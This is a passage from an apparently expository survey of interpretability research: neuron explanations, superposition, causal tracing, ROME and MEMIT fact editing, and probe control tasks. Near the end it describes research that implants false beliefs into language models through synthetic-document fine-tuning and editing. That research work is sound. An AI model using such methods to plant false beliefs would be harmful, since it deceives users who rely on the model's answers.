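where x is the block's input at one word, kᵢ contains the weights into neuron i, vᵢ contains the weights out of it, and φ is the activation function. The neuron's activation is φ(x · kᵢ). Suppose x is (1, 2), kᵢ is (0.5, 1) and φ leaves positive numbers unchanged. The activation is then 2.5, and if vᵢ is (0.2, −0.4), the neuron adds (0.5, −1) to the output.

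In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020), Mor Geva and colleagues pointed out that the formula for a feed-forward layer is almost the same as the one for a key-value memory, which compares its input with stored keys and returns a weighted mix of the matching values. The main difference is that a key-value memory uses softmax to make the weights add up to 1. Geva and colleagues conjectured that each neuron's key matches some pattern in the text and that its value favors the words that tend to follow that pattern.

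In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (2021), Dai and colleagues extended this idea to facts. They gave the model sentences with a blank, such as one missing the name of Canada's capital, and used integrated gradients to score how much each neuron contributed to the right answer. They called the neurons that scored highly across different wordings of the same fact "knowledge neurons". Setting these neurons to zero made the correct answer less likely, and amplifying them made it more likely. They acknowledged that filling in blanks is a narrow test, because people and models can also express knowledge indirectly, for instance in reasoning.

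Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, applied the same search to grammar. In BERT, they found one neuron with high scores for both "this" and "that" and another with high scores for "these" and "those". Choosing between "this" and "these" depends on grammar rather than facts about the world, so finding a few neurons with high scores for an answer can't show that those neurons store knowledge. Suppressing the neurons changed word probabilities but had little effect on which word the model preferred. For example, if the right word falls from 0.6 to 0.4 while its rival rises from 0.2 to 0.3, the model still prefers the right word.

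The search method is also part of the reason so few neurons are found. In the version used by Niu and colleagues, a neuron must reach at least 20% of the highest score on at least 70% of the prompts. They then adjust the 70% threshold in steps of 5 percentage points until two to five neurons remain. They concluded that MLP blocks store "token expression patterns" rather than knowledge. This is a serious objection to the name "knowledge neuron", but a weaker objection to studying neurons, because a neuron for singular words is very easy to interpret.

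### The BERT illusion

A bigger problem was that a neuron could seem to have a clear meaning in one set of texts and a different meaning in another. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, collected about 625,000 sentences from four sources: Quora questions, two samples of Wikipedia and a collection of novels. They chose neurons from BERT's last layer and, for each neuron, read the ten sentences from each source that activated it most.

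On Quora, the sentences that activated neuron 221 most strongly were questions about the meaning of songs. In a sample of Wikipedia, they described events on particular dates, such as a pilot ramming a German bomber in September 1940. In novels, they described characters taking something out of a pocket or a bag. Most readers who saw only one of these lists would have thought they understood the neuron. On average, the researchers found 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the four sources.

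They also compared neurons with random directions. Two people looked for a pattern in each set of ten sentences, without knowing whether the set held top examples or a random sample. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons, 82% of the sets for random directions and 14% of the random samples. Bau and colleagues had found that random directions in AlexNet matched far fewer concepts than neurons did, but they had measured the match over a whole collection of pictures, not just the top ones.

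This probably happens because BERT places similar sentences close together and each dataset covers its own region of activation space. Suppose a layer has two neurons. In one dataset, sentences about songs have activations near (3, 5) and sentences about cooking near (1, 4). In another, sentences about battles are near (3, −5) and sentences about football near (1, −4). The sentences that most activate the first neuron will then be about songs in one dataset and battles in the other, although the neuron represents neither. Bolukbasi and colleagues found that a linear classifier could easily identify which dataset a sentence came from using its activations. They recommend checking any interpretation on several datasets.

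Their result applies less directly to the neurons in MLP blocks. They studied the 768 numbers in the vector that BERT's last layer outputs for a whole sentence. No activation function acts on these numbers one at a time, so there was less reason to expect each of them to have its own meaning.

### Superposition

MLP neurons can also be hard to interpret. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) contrasts a neuron that responds only to French text with one that responds to six unrelated short sequences of words. Neurons like the second are called polysemantic, and the usual explanation for them is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has neurons.

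For example, a layer with two neurons can represent three features if it gives them directions 120 degrees apart: French as (1, 0), chess as (−0.5, 0.87) and recipes as (−0.5, −0.87). Later layers can detect a feature by taking the dot product of the activations and its direction. When only French is present, the result is 1 for French and −0.5 for each of the others, and a ReLU sets the negative values to zero. When French and chess are both present, the activations are (0.5, 0.87), and the result for each of the two is only 0.5. The network can tolerate such errors if features rarely occur together. If each is present in 1% of texts, independently of the others, any two occur together in only one text in 10,000.

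As in the earlier example with cats and chairs, a single neuron is then a poor guide, because the first neuron's activation is −0.5 for both chess and recipes.

In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Nelson Elhage and colleagues showed that small artificial networks learn arrangements of this kind. Some of these networks had both clear and polysemantic neurons, as researchers also see in real models. Elhage and colleagues expected superposition to carry over to real networks but were much less certain about the geometric details. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) credits their paper with triggering efforts to recover the features by dictionary learning, the family of methods that includes SAEs. An SAE gives each of the three features in the example its own entry, so nobody has to interpret the two neurons.

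### Explaining every neuron in GPT-2

In May 2023, shortly before SAEs became popular, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI tried to explain all the MLP neurons in GPT-2 XL automatically, using GPT-4 (*Language models can explain neurons in language models*). GPT-2 XL has 307,200 of these neurons, with 6,400 in each of its 48 layers.

"Language models can explain neurons in language models" (2023) used GPT-4 to explain individual neurons in GPT-2 XL. The researchers ran GPT-2 XL on about 60,000 excerpts of 64 tokens (words or word fragments) and recorded every neuron's activation at every token. For each neuron, they showed GPT-4 the five excerpts with the highest activations, with the activation next to each token, and asked for a short explanation of what the neuron responds to. Then they gave another copy of GPT-4 the explanation and some new excerpts, without activations, and had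 it predict the activation at each token. The explanation's score is the correlation between predicted and true activations.

Suppose a neuron's activations on "a long dull film" are 0, 0, 4 and 0, because it responds only to "dull". If the explanation is "complaints", the simulating model might predict 0, 5, 5 and 0, for a correlation of 0.58. Predictions of 0, 0, 10 and 0 would score 1, since correlation doesn't depend on scale.

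OpenAI reported that over 1,000 neurons had explanations that scored at least 0.8, but that the vast majority scored poorly and most of the well-explained neurons were not very interesting. In *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (2023), Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues reran the code on neurons chosen at random from every layer, using a weaker model to simulate the activations, and got an average score of only 0.12. The 1,000 best-explained neurons were mostly in early layers. A simpler prompt, which lists the most active words after the excerpt instead of giving a number for every token, was less than half as long. It raised the scores when GPT-3.5 wrote the explanations, but made no clear difference with GPT-4.

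Bills and colleagues also tried to find directions that were easier to explain than neurons. *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024) describes how the team started from a random direction, had GPT-4 explain it, adjusted the direction so that its activations better matched the predicted ones, and repeated these steps. In layer 10, the resulting directions scored 0.718 on average, compared with 0.147 for neurons. The comparison favors the directions because the procedure had optimized them for this score, but the result gave researchers another reason to look beyond neurons.

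A high correlation doesn't show that the explanation captures what the neuron does for the model. Bills and colleagues therefore also proposed to replace the neuron's activations with the predicted ones and measure how much GPT-2's output changes:

ablation score = 1 − (change with predicted activations) / (change with the neuron's average activation)

The score is 1 if the predictions leave the output unchanged and 0 if they do no better than the average. Because this score takes much more computation, the team mostly relied on the correlation.

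### A stricter test

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested 300 of the roughly 1,700 neuron explanations that had scored at least 0.8. They interpreted each one as a claim that the neuron is active on everything the explanation describes and on nothing else. They had GPT-3.5 write sentences containing words that fit the explanation, then checked whether the neuron was active on those words. They also searched a large body of text for words that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether those words fit the explanation.

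The neurons were active on 64% of the words that fit their explanations (precision), and only 50% of the words that activated them fit (recall). For example, a neuron explained as "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" but not "Thursday" in the test sentences, and was also active in a sentence about the Declaration of Independence. Among these 300 neurons, the original score did not predict which explanations would do well, although the narrow range of scores makes a relationship harder to detect.

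An explanation can be half wrong and still get a perfect score, because the score was a correlation computed on five top excerpts and five random ones. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000" but its explanation is "the years 2000 and 2001". The error affects the score only if one of the random excerpts contains "2001". If 0.1% of excerpts contain it, the chance of that is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5%. In the new test, half of the words that fit the explanation would be "2001", so precision would be 0.5.

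This test is somewhat harsh, since it counts any activation above zero, while OpenAI had claimed only that the best explanations account for most of a neuron's strongest activations. The other experiment, which is harder to dismiss, used tasks that depend on a concept, such as completing "The year after 2023 is". If some neurons represent the year, replacing their activations with those from "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001. Huang and colleagues ranked neurons by the scores of their explanations and replaced the activations of the top ones. On most tasks, this changed the answer about as often as doing the same to random neurons. Neurons chosen because their activations followed the concept in the test sentences had a much greater effect, but changing the answer usually took hundreds of them. The researchers found no task in which changing one neuron was enough.

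They also questioned whether ordinary language is precise enough to describe neurons. More than 30% of OpenAI's explanations contain the words "related to", and it isn't clear whether "pizza and related food items" includes pasta. *NeuronScope* (2026) similarly argues that forcing a neuron into a single description produces vague generalizations.

### The return of the neuron

By 2025, SAEs had drawn criticism too, and researchers began to compare them directly with neurons. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) states its conclusion in its title. Arora and colleagues found circuits of neurons in Llama 3.1 8B that were about as small as circuits of SAE features. They made two changes to the usual comparison.

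The more important change Arora and colleagues made was to count the activations φ(x · kᵢ) as the neurons. Earlier comparisons had used the numbers in an MLP block's output, each of which is a sum over all the neurons. The activation function acts on each activation separately, which encourages the network to keep different features in different neurons. This change made the circuits about 100 times smaller and closed most of the gap with SAEs. Ranking the neurons with RelP instead of integrated gradients closed the rest.

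Arora and colleagues tested the circuits on subject-verb agreement, using four types of sentence. In the simplest, the model has to continue "The parents" with "are" and not "is". In a harder type, another noun comes between the subject and the verb, as in "The secretaries near the cars". For each type, they ranked the neurons on 300 pairs of sentences that differ in whether the subject is singular or plural, then tested the circuit on 40 new pairs. With about 200 of the model's roughly 459,000 MLP neurons left intact and the rest held at their average activations, the model preferred the right verb almost as strongly as before. Holding only those 200 at their averages removed nearly all of the preference.

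A few neurons are enough for this task, but the task is narrow: the sentences follow fixed templates, and the model chooses between two forms of one verb. Attention heads were also left out of the circuit, so they kept working normally. Arora and colleagues got good results even without using the paired sentences to rank neurons, which matters because ordinary text doesn't come in such pairs. But when they also traced the connections between neurons, they needed about 100,000 connections, too many for anyone to read in a diagram, to reproduce just over 80% of the model's preference.

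They then turned to questions like the one about the capital of the state containing Dallas, which Anthropic's researchers had studied with transcoders. Their method selected 257 neurons for the Dallas question, and from these they picked by hand 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions. They sorted the 23 into six groups, such as neurons for Texas and neurons for naming a capital. An improved version of OpenAI's 2023 procedure had produced the descriptions by writing 20 for each neuron and keeping the one that best predicted its activations. For five of the six groups, scaling the group's activations up or down changed the model's top answer. When they suppressed the Texas neurons, for example, the model named a state capital other than Austin.

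By changing the activation of a single neuron, Arora and colleagues could make the model answer with the state instead of the capital on most of 50 similar questions. The neuron's description was the word "is" when referring to state capitals. Huang and colleagues had found no such neuron in GPT-2 XL. The two studies used different models and tasks, and they also chose neurons differently. Huang and colleagues started from neurons with good explanations, while Arora and colleagues started from neurons with a large estimated effect on the answer and read the descriptions afterward.

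Neurons have practical advantages over SAE features. They are part of the model, so there is no reconstruction error, and researchers don't have to train another network to find them. Arora and colleagues argue that new methods for finding features should at least outperform neurons. But a circuit of a few hundred neurons is still too large for a person to interpret easily, and the 23 neurons in the Dallas example were selected from among the clearest.

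### Training models to have readable neurons

Another approach is to change the model. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small models on Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in each weight matrix to zero, gradually keeping fewer as training went on. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron then has only a few input and output connections, which makes the model less likely to spread a concept over many neurons.

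They tested the models on 20 simple tasks with two possible continuations, such as choosing whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could still do the task when they held the rest of the model at its average activation. These circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model that predicted code about equally well.

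The circuit for closing strings handles quotation marks, as the quotation cell of 2015 did, but this time the researchers could trace every step. One neuron in the first MLP block is active on both single and double quotation marks, and another is positive on double marks and negative on single ones. Ten layers later, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal from it. The copied signal determines which closing mark the model predicts. The whole circuit has nine connections.

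Another circuit determines whether a list in the code needs one closing bracket or two. It marks each opening bracket, averages the marks over the text so far, and uses a high average as a sign of a list inside a list. Gao and colleagues predicted that the circuit would fail on long lists, because extra tokens lower the average. Two opening brackets in 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but two in 40 tokens give 0.05, which is less than the 0.1 from a single bracket in 10 tokens. The sparse model did make this unexpected error on long lists, which is much stronger evidence for the explanation than a plausible label would be. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same error, so what the researchers learned from the sparse model also applied to them.

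Gao and colleagues chose the three circuits because they seemed simple, and working out each one by hand took about a day. Some neurons and channels in these circuits also responded to other things in ordinary code, and in harder tasks concepts were still spread over several neurons. The greatest obstacle is that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability, so Gao and colleagues don't expect anyone to build a leading model this way.

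They therefore tried training a sparse model alongside an existing ordinary one, linking their activations so that changes to the sparse model could carry over to the ordinary one. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark from double to single, the ordinary model became much more likely to write a single mark. A similar change to a signal for whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect. Both tests used a small four-layer model.

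*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) extends the idea from neurons to single weights. In sparse models, a substantial share of the nonzero weights had individual explanations, far more than in Pythia-70M, an ordinary small language model used for comparison.

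## Causal tracing and the editing of facts

Researchers looking for knowledge neurons scored neurons one at a time. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Meng, Bau and colleagues instead looked for the layer and the word at which a language model recalls a fact. They called their version of activation patching causal tracing, and used it to choose which weights to change so that the model would state a different fact. Later researchers found that causal tracing is a poor guide to where an edit will work.

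### Tracing one sentence

GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, completes "The Space Needle is in the city of" with "Seattle". To trace this fact, Meng and colleagues run the model three times. In the clean run, they record its activations at every word and layer. In the second run, they add random noise to the vectors that represent the subject, "The Space Needle", so the model usually loses the answer. The third run has the same noise, but they restore the residual stream at one word and one layer to its value from the clean run, and let the rest of the computation continue from there. If P is the probability of "Seattle", then

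total effect = P(clean) − P(noised)

indirect effect = P(noised, one state restored) − P(noised)

As an invented example, suppose P is 0.90 in the clean run, 0.05 with noise and 0.45 after restoring the state at "Needle" in layer 15. The total effect is 0.85 and the indirect effect of that state is 0.40. Repeating the third run for every word and layer maps where restoring a state brings back the answer.

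Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring states near the end of the sentence in the last layers recovered much of this, as expected, because the model is about to answer there. A more surprising second peak appeared at the last word of the subject in the middle layers, where restoring a single state in layer 15 of 48 recovered 8.7 points. At that word, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6.

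Meng and colleagues also restored states while holding the MLP outputs at that word at their noised values. Restoring states in the lowest layers then lost its effect, while restoring those in higher layers kept most of it. They concluded that MLP blocks in the middle layers take in the subject's name and add facts about the subject to the residual stream, and that attention later copies the relevant fact to the end of the sentence. They also conjectured that any of the middle MLP blocks could store a given fact equally well.

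### Writing a new fact into one layer

To test this account, they tried to change a fact by editing one MLP block. Their method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), treats the block's outgoing weights as a memory. Let k be the list of the block's neuron activations at the last word of the subject, and W the matrix of outgoing weights. The block then outputs Wk, so k works like a key and Wk like the value stored under it.

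The researchers get the key for the Space Needle, k\*, by averaging the activations at the last word of the name over about 50 short random texts that end with it. They find the new value, v\*, by using gradient descent to search for an output that makes the model answer, say, "Paris" while hardly changing how it continues "The Space Needle is a". They then find new weights Ŵ that give v\* for k\* and change the outputs for other keys as little as possible.

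Write the existing keys as the columns of a matrix K and their values as the columns of V. If W already fits these pairs as well as possible, then WC = VKᵀ, where C = KKᵀ records how strongly the neurons are active, alone and together, in ordinary text. Minimizing ‖ŴK − V‖² subject to Ŵk\* = v\* gives (Ŵ − W)C = Λk\*ᵀ for some vector Λ, and therefore

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, with Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

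The change is "rank one", meaning that it is a column times a row. Suppose a block has two neurons, one output and weights of (1, 1). If k\* is (1, 1), the output is 2, and suppose it should be 7 for the new fact. Let C have 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so that the first neuron is usually more active. Then C⁻¹k\* = (0.25, 1), Λ = 5/1.25 = 4, and the weights change by (1, 4) to (2, 5). This makes the output for k\* 7, and most of the change is to the weight of the neuron that is less active on other text.

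Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, their dataset of 21,919 false statements. An edit succeeds if the model gives the new answer a higher probability than the old one. The new answer should also be more probable when the prompt is rephrased, but the old answer should remain more probable for similar subjects, such as other buildings in Seattle. The table shows results for 7,500 edits to GPT-2 XL.

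| Method | New fact | Rephrased prompts | Similar subjects unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Editing knowledge neurons | 28.7% | 28.0% | 72.9% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

After an edit changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model wrote that Curie was known for inventing the first vaccine. The edits work in only one direction, so a model edited to place the Space Needle in Paris might not name it when asked for a Paris landmark.

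They then tried ROME at every layer and at different words. Edits worked best at the last word of the subject, and edits at layer 18, close to the peak in the traces, carried over best to rephrased prompts. Meng and colleagues took this as evidence that they understood where and how the model stores facts.

### Traces and edits, fact by fact

That comparison used averages over many facts. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) compared traces and edits for each fact separately in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*. They used 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers, completed correctly. The traces of many facts peaked outside layers 4 to 9, where researchers usually edit this model. Some peaked in layers 1 to 3, for example, and others in layers 16 to 20. If facts are easiest to change where the model stores them, a fact traced to layer 18 should be harder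 to edit at layer 6 than one traced to layer 6.

Hase and colleagues found that the results of causal tracing barely predicted whether an edit would succeed. At layer 6, the correlation between a fact's tracing effect and the success of the edit was −0.13, and in most other layers it was close to zero. Across nine layers, the choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, while the tracing effect alone explained 1.6%. Together they explained 94.8%.

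ROME's average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last. Nearly every edit succeeds in those layers, which leaves little variation for a trace to predict, and the 94.7% presumably reflects mostly the failure of edits in the last layer. On rephrased prompts, a harder measure, the choice of layer explained 27.9% of the variation in success, and adding the traces raised this to 30.3%, so they were nearly useless there too.

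Inserting a false fact may be the wrong kind of edit to compare with tracing, so Hase and colleagues tried four other kinds. They made each kind of edit with ROME, with its successor MEMIT (which spreads the change over several layers), and with two forms of fine-tuning. One of their prompts was "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in". The table shows how much more variation the traces explained beyond the choice of layer, using the largest increase among the four methods.

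| Purpose of the edit | Added by the traces |
|---|---|
| Replace "Spain" with "Sweden" | 0.2 points |
| Produce the answer the model gives when the subject is noised | 1.5 points |
| Make "Spain" less likely | 0.3 points |
| Make "Spain" more likely | 1.1 points |
| Produce "Spain" even when the subject is noised | 3.2 points |

The last edit has no practical use, but it reproduces the conditions of tracing. Even for this edit, researchers would do better to ignore the traces and always edit an early or middle layer.

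The finding also held for other models, datasets and tracing methods. For 74 of the facts, the trace was concentrated in a few layers, which made it clearer which layers it pointed to. The traces added only 0.2 points for ROME on these facts.

### Do tracing and editing answer different questions?

Hase and colleagues concluded that causal tracing shows where a model carries information about a fact while it processes a sentence, whereas editing shows where a change in the weights can alter the answer. They suggest that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do."

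This is plausible because every layer adds to the same residual stream. Suppose layer 6 adds 3 to the score for "Seattle" and no other layer contributes. Tracing will identify layer 6. But an edit that makes layer 10 add 8 to the score for "Paris" will change the answer, although layer 10 stored no information about the Space Needle. Meng and colleagues conjectured that any middle layer could store a fact, which also implies that edits should work in many places. But this conjecture fits badly with their use of successful edits to confirm where facts are stored.

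The difference between the two questions is probably only part of the explanation. If it were all of it, making the questions more alike should bring back a strong relation. The last row of the table tests this, and the relation there is statistically clear but tiny. Another reason may be that tracing measures storage poorly. A stored fact shouldn't move when someone rephrases the question, but *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) reports that the location of the Eiffel Tower traced to layer 16 with one wording, layer 12 with another and layer 20 with a third. These are only a few examples.

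Some newer results seem to contradict Hase and colleagues. *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) found that edits worked better at the layers and words with larger tracing effects. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compared tracing effects with edit success across the layers of two models that generate text by filling in masked words. The rank correlation was 0.98 in LLaDA but 0.33 in Dream, where edits kept working in layers with weak tracing effects. Such comparisons across layers are closer to the one Meng and colleagues made. Tracing may therefore help someone find a good range of layers for editing a new model, even if it doesn't help them choose the layer for a particular fact.

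### How noise and scoring shape the map

The peak at the last word of the subject depends partly on how researchers run the experiment. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) repeated the MLP tracing on GPT-2 XL with 145 pairs of prompts. They compared adding noise with replacing the subject with a similar one, such as "The Colosseum" for "The Eiffel Tower". Noise produced a clear peak around layer 16, two to five times as high as the hardly noticeable peak from replacement.

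Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise disrupts the model as well as removing information, because such inputs never appeared in training. Their evidence comes from the names task in GPT-2 small. On normal prompts, the heads that copy the name into the answer give 0.58 of their attention to the right name. After a replacement, these heads behave the same way with the roles of the names switched, but with noise they split their attention, with 0.26 on one name and 0.21 on the other. Restoring the heads that normally direct them recovered the full logit difference after a replacement, but only about half of it with noise. Zhang and Nanda don't claim that noise always exaggerates the peak, and in some arithmetic tasks replacement gave a sharper one.

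The robustness tests that Hase and colleagues describe don't include replacing the subject, which leaves a gap in their case. Besides noise, they tried setting activations to zero, but that can also put a model in a state that never occurs in training.

The results also depend on how effects are scored. With noise as the corruption and probability as the score, the effects at the last word fragment of the subject added up to 1.74 times those at the middle fragments. When the score was the logit difference instead, the ratio was 0.77, so the middle fragments had the larger total effect. Scoring by probability can also miss components that work against the right answer. If the second prompt has reduced the probability to 0.03, restoring a harmful component can lower it by at most 0.03.

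Meng and colleagues had also restored the outputs of ten neighboring MLP blocks at once. Zhang and Nanda found that this gave a peak 1.59 times as high as restoring each block separately and adding up the effects, and that the peak for single blocks was fairly weak. A simple threshold can produce such a joint effect. If two blocks each add 1 to a score and the answer changes only above 1.5, restoring either one leaves the answer unchanged, while restoring both changes it. A peak for ten blocks is therefore a finding about the group, not the block in the middle.

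Zhang and Nanda recommend replacing words where possible, measuring the logit difference, and patching single layers before groups. They also advise varying which words are replaced, because this determines which information the experiment traces. On the names task, replacing the second mention of the subject did not reveal most of the heads that copy the answer, but replacing the first mention and the correct name did.

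### Edits that work at random locations

Researchers often take a successful edit as evidence that they have found where a behavior is located. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, tested this inference on the truthfulness experiment by Li, Patel and colleagues, who had used probes to choose attention heads and then shifted those heads' outputs. The model has 1,024 heads, and the probes select 16 of them.

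Shifting the selected heads in the original way made answers more truthful, while shifting 16 random heads often had no noticeable effect. But the original shift is rough and computed from the same activations as the probes, so it may suit the heads that the probes favor. Wang and Veitch therefore used pairs of true and false answers to train the best edit they could find for each set of heads. With these edits, the 16 selected heads did about as well as fine-tuning that wasn't restricted to particular heads, but the same random heads that had failed before often did too.

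They then edited 24 randomly chosen heads, one at a time. For 5 of them, the edit worked as well as the unrestricted fine-tuning, and the probes had not been accurate on any of those 5. If five different heads can each control truthfulness, a successful edit to one of them can't show that truthfulness is located there.

The trained edits were a little less local than this suggests. They changed the output of only the chosen heads, but the strength of the change depended on all the heads in the layer. Truthfulness is also a broad behavior, and a single fact might be easier to locate. The selected heads did keep a slight advantage on multiple-choice questions. Still, the experiment sets a reasonable minimum standard. An edit supports a claim about location only if equally well-trained edits elsewhere do worse. ROME would struggle to meet this standard in GPT-J, where its edits worked in nearly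 every layer Hase and colleagues tried.

### Edits under realistic tests

An edit can be useful even if it shows nothing about how the model stores facts. By 2025, researchers were reporting success rates of about 96%. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) found that lenient tests accounted for much of this success. They collected 19,249 questions from ordinary question-answering datasets and used six editing methods to correct a model's mistakes, one at a time. When they judged complete answers, the average success rate in Llama-2-7b-chat was 38.5%.

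Earlier tests had often given the model the correct answer word by word as it wrote, a practice called teacher forcing. For example, an edit might be meant to make the model say that Grete Stern married Horacio Coppola. If the model began with the wrong first name, the test still supplied "Horacio" and could then give credit for "Coppola". The tests also cut off the output once it was as long as the right answer. Without the cutoff, one edited model answered a question about the first Nobel Prize in physics by repeating "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen". Letting Llama-3-8b stop on its own lowered ROME's success rate from 78.3% to 55.6%.

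The average of 38.5% is somewhat unfair to ROME. A corrected version succeeded 58.5% of the time and MEMIT 55.2%, while two methods that store new facts in added components succeeded 1.2% and 21.6% of the time. But a constrained form of fine-tuning, which doesn't require a theory of where the model stores facts, did slightly better than all of these, at 61.1%.

Repeated edits were far more damaging. After 1,000 edits in sequence, ROME's success rate was about 0.1% in all three models tested, and the edited models did almost as badly on unrelated questions. Fine-tuning still succeeded 23% to 53% of the time. Meng and colleagues had said that ROME was a tool for studying single facts, so its result is no surprise. MEMIT was meant for many facts at once, but its success rate stayed below 30% even when it made all 1,000 edits together.

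Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, tested whether edited models learn the meaning of the new fact. They made 2,000 edits, such as changing Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue from French to English, with each of nine methods descended from this work. They then tried negated prompts like "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not". On facts from CounterFact, Llama-3-8B edited with MEMIT gave the new answer to 98.2% of the ordinary prompts, but also to 69.4% of the negated ones. In Qwen2.5-7B, the same method scored 93.4% on ordinary prompts, yet the model judged statements of the new facts correctly only 37.3% of the time.

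The design of ROME and its relatives helps explain this. A language model reads from left to right, so its activations at "Darrieux" can't depend on whether "is" or "is not" comes next. The edited block adds the same push toward "English" in both cases, and only later layers can take account of the "not". But Liu and colleagues overstate their results when they say that all nine methods collapse on all four datasets. On one dataset, MEMIT gave the new answer to 77.5% of ordinary prompts and only 6.2% of negated ones. An unedited model may also complete "is not" with "French", so the failure rates are most informative when compared with how often that happens.

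### Patching, localization and editing in 2026

Activation patching has become a standard tool, though less often in its original form, which adds noise to the input. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, for example, uses a second prompt instead of noise and measures effects by the logit difference, much as Zhang and Nanda recommend.

Researchers still use tracing to choose which layers to edit, though the argument for doing so has weakened. *Moir* (2026) traces six model versions and edits the layers with the largest effects. In Qwen3, the largest effect moved from layer 8 to layer 14 after the model was trained to follow instructions, so a range chosen for one version may not suit another. *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) compared editing layers chosen by tracing with editing the last three. Edits to the traced layers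 succeeded 95.2% of the time, and edits to the last three 94.8%. The gap was larger, 75.0% against 70.9%, on one test of whether the edit generalizes.

Others have changed how they choose where to edit. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) uses gradients instead of traces, and *Where Identity Lives* (2026), which tries to make models forget particular people, checks its traces by transplanting weights. As *LACUNA* (2026) points out, nobody knows which parameters really hold a given piece of knowledge, and none of these methods solves that problem. Using one attribution method to define the right location and another to find it would show only that the two agree.

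Editing remains an active research topic, and researchers now test it more strictly. *EtCon* (2025) adopted the evaluation by Yang and colleagues, in which a second model judges complete answers. *CRANE* (2026) found a new failure in models that reason step by step about images and text, where edits deep enough to generalize can destroy the format of the reasoning.

Fine-tuning now looks like the better way to implant a fact that a model will act on. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tried to implant 24 false claims in Llama 3.3 70B, such as that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. They compared AlphaEdit, a leading descendant of ROME, with fine-tuning on 40,000 synthetic documents that treat the claim as true. They then tested the models on tasks such as writing code for a smart oven, estimating a bakery's maintenance costs, and defending the claim against another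 model's objections.

AlphaEdit did poorly throughout, often implanting one aspect of a claim without its consequences. The comparison put it at a disadvantage, because Slocum and colleagues had to break each detailed story into single-sentence edits. The failure still matters, though, because a useful fact usually has consequences. The fine-tuned models generally used the false claims in their work and kept to them under pressure, but fine-tuning was less reliable for claims that contradict basic knowledge. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law in physics problems but could identify it as false when asked to find the error in a text that stated it.

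## Tests and baselines that later methods inherited

Researchers found many of the problems described so far with three kinds of test. They ran a method on a network that had learned nothing relevant, planted a fault and checked whether the method revealed it, or compared the method with something much simpler. They now apply the same tests to probes, SAEs and circuits, in some cases years after those methods became popular.

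### Random labels for probes

A year after the randomization test for saliency maps, Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced a test for linear probes in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. When a probe is accurate, the activations may encode the property, or the probe may have learned the task from its training examples. To separate these explanations, Hewitt and Liang gave probes a second task that they could solve only by memorizing.

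In the ordinary task, the probe assigns each word one of 45 parts of speech. In the control task, every word in the vocabulary gets one of these labels at random and keeps it wherever it appears. "Cat" might always count as a preposition and "ran" as an adjective. Grammar doesn't help here, so the probe has to recognize each word and remember its label. Hewitt and Liang then computed

selectivity = accuracy on the ordinary task − accuracy on the control task

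They tested probes on the first layer of ELMo, an early language model.

| Probe | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The largest probe's extra 0.1 points may reflect its greater capacity to memorize rather than anything about ELMo. On a harder task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, a probe with one hidden layer reached 92.3% accuracy, compared with 93.0% on the control version.

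Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but they were more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Accuracy may be higher on the first layer just because words are easier to tell apart there.

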